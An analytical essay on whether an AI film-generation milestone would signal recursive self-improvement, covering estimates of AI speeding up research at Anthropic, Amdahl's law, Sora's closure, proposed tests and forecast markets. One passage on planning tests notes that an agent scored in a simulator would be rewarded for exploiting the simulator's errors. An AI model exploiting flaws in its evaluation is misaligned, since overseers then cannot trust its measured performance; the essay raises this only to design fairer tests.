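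Anthropic's published estimates were a little lower. In August, the company reported that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not find a sustained twofold acceleration. It estimated a factor of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher than that because it included unreleased models. Some of these numbers describe the pace of research and others the pace of improvement in the models, so they don't form a trend.

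Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate of their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, or double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5, reports The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken literally, a twelvefold gain over 16 points of capability would just meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold:

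e<sup>16/6.5</sup> ≈ 12

But the newest internal models are probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their threshold would be higher. METR also considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

If METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research substantially, but that is different from self-acceleration. A company that gives everyone better tools may work twice as fast permanently without speeding up any further. Anthropic's supply of chips also kept growing, so the data don't show what would happen if AI were the only thing improving. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, chips or data would be serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this.

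Progress has also sped up before for other reasons, and a single breakthrough can look like the start of a feedback loop for a year or so. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 too.

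### What AI researchers still can't do

AI agents have done less well when left alone with a research problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one of the papers. Two papers are a small sample, but the result fits the other evidence that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging it.

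The NanoGPT speedrun gives a more exact comparison. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, most of it spent on ideas that didn't work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March. AI agents had made only small contributions to the speedrun before then. The test is fairly hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but an automated AI researcher would face the same difficulty.

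People are also becoming the slowest part of the process. Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This could mean that research will soon speed up a lot, once agents need less supervision, or that supervision is the difficult part and will stay slow for years.

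### Where a film model would fit

None of this progress required a model that can make films. A film model would affect the loop directly only if it took over some part of the research.

Suppose, generously, that it removed 5% of all research work. It might generate training videos for other models, for example, or test whether a system can follow what happens in a long recording. If the researchers no longer had to spend any time on these tasks, the speed-up would be

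1 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.05

The film model would make research about 5% faster. If software efficiency triples each year, it doubles every 7.6 months, and the film model would shorten that to about 7.2 months. Making the model a thousand times better wouldn't speed up research any further, because the other 95% of the work would take as long as before.

Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*. For example, human review became the constraint at Anthropic when Claude began to write most of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Under this law, AI has to remove half of all research work to double the speed of research, and 90% to make it ten times as fast.

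For the loop to keep accelerating, each improvement has to help produce the next one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Better software can let the same chips do more AI research, or it can reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. A coding agent that learns to debug its own experiments reduces that share. A film model that gets better at lighting and continuity does neither, unless its developers discover something that also works outside film generation.

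A model that kept track of a two-hour film all at once would need a very good memory and a way to search it without much computation. Language models that work on long research projects need the same things, so a method invented for film could make them better researchers. The useful product would then be the method, which developers could equally well have found while working on language models.

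### The slower route through robots and factories

A film model could also contribute through the physical world. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improving software, AI improving chip technology, and AI increasing chip production. Video models could help with the third by training robots in simulation, if those robots then helped to build factories, power stations and data centres.

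This route avoids the 5% calculation, because more chips would help with almost every kind of AI research. It would also relieve the shortage of computing power that might stop a takeoff driven by software alone. But it is slower than improving software, which can reach every chip in a company within days. Someone has to build the robots first, and a chip factory takes years to finish even with a full workforce.

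The world's AI computing capacity has already been doubling about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and companies have achieved this mainly by spending more money. To speed up this growth, robots would have to relieve whatever limits construction, which isn't always labour. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

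So the physical route could support a takeoff over many years, but it seems unlikely to produce one in months. It could matter more if a shortage of chips stalls the software loop, because progress would then depend on how quickly people and robots can make chips.

A film model might help more quickly by earning money that its owner could spend on chips. The best evidence on this is what happened to Sora.

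### Why did OpenAI close Sora?

OpenAI decided to wind down Sora in March 2026, about six months after releasing Sora 2. It said that it needed to focus as demand for its computing power grew, and that the Sora research team would continue to work on simulating the world to advance robotics.

OpenAI may regard video as peripheral to self-improvement. If its leaders had shared Peebles's hope for a general world simulator, and had expected a better video model to speed up their research soon, they would have had a strong reason to keep paying for it, even at a loss. Instead, they shut it down in the same months in which OpenAI's researchers sharply increased their use of coding agents. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run such agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

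The other reading is that Sora cost too much for what it earned. Generating video for the public uses a lot of chips, and people who make clips for fun don't usually pay much for them. A company can close a product like that and still think the research behind it is important. OpenAI's stated decision to keep the research team supports this reading, although companies often say something similar when they close a product, and it is easy to say.

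The two readings are compatible. When chips were scarce, OpenAI preferred to use them for coding and language models, which earned more money and also helped with research. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a film model would cause takeoff directly, because OpenAI had one of the best video models and a stated aim of automating AI research, but chose not to use the model for that aim. It is weaker evidence about far better video models, since nobody at OpenAI had one to try.

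Unlike OpenAI, Google still sells video generation, and it is developing Genie, which it hopes to use for training agents. But Google also makes its own chips and owns YouTube, so video may be a more valuable business for Google than for OpenAI. Its continued investment doesn't show that it expects video models to do AI research, nor does OpenAI's withdrawal show that they never could.

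## Which milestones would separate a better simulator from a system that improves itself?

A video model could improve until nobody could tell its films from a studio's and still contribute nothing to the next generation of AI. People need tests that a better simulator would fail to find out whether AI is starting to improve itself. The table lists eight possible tests, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence of self-improvement.

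| Test | Latest reading (November 2026) | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| A two-hour film from one prompt, with no human selection | Not passed. The 108-minute Hodgson film needed repeated human correction | AI can write, direct and edit |
| The same film from a single model | Not passed. The longest clips last about 30 seconds | One model can keep track of a consistent world for two hours |
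| Correct predictions of real experiments outside the training range | Not passed. The best unmodified models score in the forties out of 100 on tabletop physics | The model has learned laws as well as examples |
| An agent that does better by planning inside the model than without it | Passed for simple robot tasks, such as moving a cup | The model predicts the effects of actions well enough to search |
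| Verified solutions to problems whose answers were not in the data | Passed in mathematics, where many new proofs have a Lean version | AI can find answers that people haven't found |
| A measurable contribution to the model's own successor | Probably passed. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research, by Anthropic's count | AI does useful AI research |
| A sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI | Close. METR's figures imply about 1.7 times | AI speeds up research a lot |
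| Progress that keeps accelerating with a fixed supply of chips | Nobody has tried it | Each improvement helps to produce the next |

### Which tests could a pure predictor pass?

A perfect predictor could pass both film tests, because it would only need to draw one likely sample from the distribution of good films. It could also pass the physics test, which measures only prediction. Predicting experiments outside the training range probably requires learning a real law, but a system can learn a law without choosing an action.

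Real pipelines are far from perfect predictors, so they also have to optimise by choosing among many attempts at each shot. A film from a pipeline would therefore be stronger evidence of optimising ability, and weaker evidence of an accurate world model, than a film from a single model.

The planning test needs optimisation by definition, since the agent has to compare actions. It is less clear whether mathematics does. To predict Yudkowsky's list of products and primes, a model would have to factor new numbers, so prediction alone could in principle solve new problems. In practice, the systems that have solved open problems were very probably trained to get answers right as well as to predict text.

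An AI could also contribute to its successor through prediction alone. A simple coding assistant suggests the next few lines of a program, and a programmer decides whether to keep them. If the assistant saves an AI company time, it has contributed to the next model, although people did the optimising. It might double the pace of research, but by Amdahl's law it couldn't keep accelerating research for long, because the choices left to people would take as much time as before.

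### How could someone fake a film?

The simplest way to cheat is to have a person choose the shots and not mention it. Alexander's film question is vulnerable to this because it accepts private systems. Under a stricter question on Manifold, nobody may join the shots or select the best next one, and the prompt can't be longer than 2,048 characters. The film must be at least 90 minutes long, available for people to pay to watch, and as good as a 2022 Hollywood film with a budget above $100 million. If traders disagree about the quality, a survey of 100 random people can settle it.

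These rules still let a company show several finished films to focus groups before releasing one, but that involves far less selection than choosing each shot. Picking the best of 1,000 films is about 10 bits of selection, while the makers of "Hell Grind" used about 6 bits per shot, or roughly 5,800 bits over 960 shots. A system that gets one shot in 64 right would practically never produce a whole film of good shots, however many films the company generated.

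A company could also tune its system to a few favourite prompts. A fairer test would freeze the system, let outsiders choose 20 prompts, and show an audience the first film it made from each.

The obvious way to fake a single-model film is to hide a pipeline behind one product name. Even without deliberate deception, a news site in October mistook Higgsfield's assembled ten-minute videos for the output of one model. Testers would have to inspect the system itself, because even if it could show the same moment from the other side of the room, it might be a pipeline with a stored 3D model of the room.

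### Physics, planning and proofs

A video model could score well on a physics test because its developers had trained it on footage of the same experiments. It is also hard to know what the training didn't cover when a model was trained on millions of hours of video. Testers could avoid both problems by building unusual apparatus after the model is finished, such as a pendulum that hangs from a moving cart and swings through syrup. They should also write the prompts themselves, so that a language model can't supply the answer.

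Planning looks better when it is compared with a weak alternative. The robot that planned with V-JEPA 2 placed a cup far more often than one that imitated demonstrations, but the two used different models, so planning may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner test would run one agent with and without planning, give both versions the same computing power, and score them in the real world, because scoring them in the simulator would reward the agent for exploiting the simulator's errors.

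Even if a problem is considered open, its answer might be in the training data, in an obscure paper or a draft that someone pasted into a chatbot. Developers can also choose which problems to announce after seeing which ones the model solved. They could rule this out by publishing the list of problems in advance and reporting every failure.

In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds, Claude can't have copied it from a published solution, because mathematicians had looked for one for more than 160 years without success. But how much the result shows about Claude depends on what Alpoge contributed.

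### Has AI helped to build its successor?

AI is almost certainly already speeding up its own development, but companies can easily exaggerate how much. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement in November. The post also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. Executives have commercial reasons to say such things, and neither man seems to have given a number.

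Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per day to estimate how much coding agents contribute. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His assumption is generous, since a company can increase the amount of code just by accepting longer programs. Others at METR disagree with his modelling, and Claude, but no other person, has checked the mathematics.

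A better test would randomly assign research tasks to people with and without AI, then compare the results. A company racing its rivals would be reluctant to run such a test for long.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

AI alone has probably not quite doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the twofold acceleration it found there. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's wider range for the total acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, would put AI's part at roughly 1.2 to 2.5 times.

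The doubling also has to last. Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, according to METR's report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution grew during that time, so the 1.7 figure applies to October, and the average for the year was presumably lower.

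Whether a company passes a threshold of two can depend on how it words its result. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold, but Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic had a reason to report a low number, because its safety policy has thresholds for automated research, and a reason to sound fast, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic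 acceleration".

How fast progress looks also depends on the baseline and the choice of models. According to Infobae, METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later period look fast, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

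OpenAI has proposed tracking *perplexity* instead, thezvi reports. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of a model's average error in bits. A model with an average error of three bits per word is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers would find it harder to tune a model to perplexity than to a benchmark, as long as they kept the test text out of the training data. But perplexity measures only prediction, so it would miss most of what a model gains from training on correct answers. AI could be improving itself quickly while its perplexity hardly changed.

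### What would a fixed supply of chips show?

A developer could tell self-acceleration from a one-off speed-up by keeping all its research chips fixed, including those that run its AI researchers, and measuring whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. In Eth and Davidson's model, with an *r* of 1.2 and a β of 1, the doublings might take 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5. With an *r* of 0.8, they would take 6 months, then 6.9, then 7.9.

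Estimates of software progress differ too widely for anyone to reliably tell a doubling time of 6 months from one of 5.2. The difference would be obvious by the tenth doubling, which would take 1.7 months if progress were accelerating and about 21 if it were slowing. But by then software would be about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, so the clearest evidence of a takeoff would come too late to be of much use as a warning.

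A developer could cheat by renting another company's AI models, which run on that company's chips, or by saving up discoveries from before the freeze. A large developer also seems very unlikely to freeze its chips voluntarily. Researchers could run a smaller version of the test now by giving each new AI model the same chips and one month to speed up a small training run, then checking whether newer models gain more even though the easy improvements have already been made.

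### When do forecasters expect the film?

Traders on Manifold have become more doubtful about the film. Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* that the price of his question jumped from about 30% to about 40% when OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024. It was 40% a year later and 38% in May 2025, when one trader remarked that Google's Veo 3 had barely moved it. By April 2026, soon after OpenAI decided to close Sora, it had fallen to 26%.

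The forecast depends heavily on the required quality. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality ...* lowers the standard to that of *The Room*, a famously bad film, and stood at 68% in September 2024. Traders seem to have doubted AI's ability to make a good film more than its ability to make a long one.

Metaculus forecasters predicted even later dates. In March 2025, their median date for a critically acclaimed AI film was July 2030, with half of the probability between July 2027 and December 2035. In October 2025, their median date for an AI film topping a streaming chart was June 2029.

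In mid-2026, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, considered a pass by January 2028 "very unlikely". It pointed out that clips last only seconds and that AI feature films depend on heavy human curation. The point about clips seems weak, because films cut every few seconds. FutureSearch also argued that the money is in tools that keep filmmakers in charge. This is more convincing, because a studio that can pay a director to choose the best of 64 takes has little reason to do without one.

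FutureSearch thought the most likely way to pass was with a pipeline that a large AI company might demonstrate privately. In May 2025, a trader on Manifold had similarly guessed that language models would get good enough to use a 30-second video model as a tool. Eighteen months later, video models generate 30-second clips and language models direct them, though not yet well.

The 26% price predates all three feature-length films of 2026 and most of the year's progress in language models. If a pipeline mainly lacks a better director, as the Hodgson film suggests, the price now looks somewhat low.

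### When do forecasters expect automated research?

Forecasts of automated research have moved much more, and in both directions. The best-known come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in 2025. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. At the start of 2026, the group expected fully autonomous coding only in the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

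AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's August update changed the dates only slightly.

METR's report in November had a much larger effect. Within a week, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's own median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks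 before 2028.

They got the late 2027 date by extending the recent trend in Anthropic's automation levels, and the mid-2028 date by extending employees' reports of their own productivity. Their earliest date, February 2027, comes from a model of AI progress, where they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

That date deserves the least weight. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. When something that unlikely happens, the few simulated futures that match it may be right, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. They also say they wrote the post in a hurry and may have made errors.

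Others are more cautious. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because their tasks are tidier than real work. He says the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted. This is a serious objection, because research is mostly messy work. But METR's finding is about how fast Anthropic's models improve, and people with better assistants can speed that up even if the assistants can't complete long tasks alone.

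OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews.ro reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company might fail completely at this goal. By November 2026, OpenAI was claiming "strong progress", according to The Indian Express. A company's target is weak evidence of when something will happen, but this one no longer looks unusually ambitious compared with outside forecasts.

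### Which is likely to come first?

AI may well automate research before it can generate a whole film. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research in 2027, while the Metaculus medians for films were 2029 and 2030. The comparison is loose because different people made these forecasts at different times, but AI's progress so far suggests the same order. AI has already solved open problems in mathematics and helped to build its successors, and it still can't make a good film on its own.

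This order is a problem for the film argument, because a film can't be an early sign of something that has already happened. It also suggests that AI can do research without first being able to simulate a film's world. A film model might still be able to do research too, if someone built one.

Some traders expect self-improving AI to produce the films, and the new forecasts make this more plausible. An AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would presumably be a good director. Take the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, a 35% chance of such an AI before 2028. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of the film is 90% with such an AI and 15% without it:

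0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.15 ≈ 41%

At the high end of the range, the answer would be about 64%. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast should therefore think the film much more likely than Manifold's traders did in April. If the 26% and the 90% are both right, the chance of such an AI before 2028 is at most about 29%. One could avoid this by assuming that the AI would arrive too late in 2027, or that nobody would use it to make a film. The forecast is also conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown, while the market price isn't.

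About three-quarters of the 41% comes from futures in which AI has already overtaken the experts. In those futures the film would be a sign of takeoff, but people would already have other strong evidence of it.

### How far should a film move a forecast of takeoff?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a rapid takeoff is near. Those are odds of 0.25 to 1. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if takeoff is near than if it isn't. All the numbers here are illustrative:

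| Evidence by the end of 2028 | Chance if takeoff is near | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film from a pipeline | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| Film from a single model | 15% | 5% | 3 | 43% |
| Acceleration with fixed chips | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |

For the pipeline film, 0.25 × 1.6 gives odds of 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%. The film changes the forecast only slightly because, as Alexander suggested in 2024, ordinary engineering could produce it anyway.

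A film generated by a single model is unlikely in either case, since a pipeline would be cheaper and easier to build. The single-model film gets a higher ratio because it would probably require a breakthrough in memory, and breakthroughs should be more common if AI is already accelerating research.

The main doubt is whether a single-model film needs a breakthrough. In Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, Tianwei Yin, who helped develop the video generator CausVid, said that generating video frame by frame keeps the computation at each step small. He expected systems to reach five minutes within about a year and an hour not long after, by combining existing technologies. If he is right that steady engineering is enough, the 5% might be 12%. The ratio would then be 1.25, and the forecast would rise only from 20% to 24%.

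With these numbers, not seeing a pipeline film by the end of 2028 would be more informative than seeing one. The likelihood ratio for no film is 20% to 50%, or 0.4, which would lower the forecast from 20% to 9%. An AI close to takeoff should be able to make a film, so continued failure would be a reason to doubt that takeoff was near.

Multiplying the ratios for both films would be a mistake, because the same advances could produce both. The ratios also shrink once better evidence is available. Suppose METR's findings and others like them have already convinced someone that the chance of a rapid takeoff is 50%. A pipeline film would then be likely whether or not takeoff was near, since language models would be improving quickly anyway. If its chance were 85% with takeoff near and 75% without, seeing one would raise the forecast from 50% to 53%.
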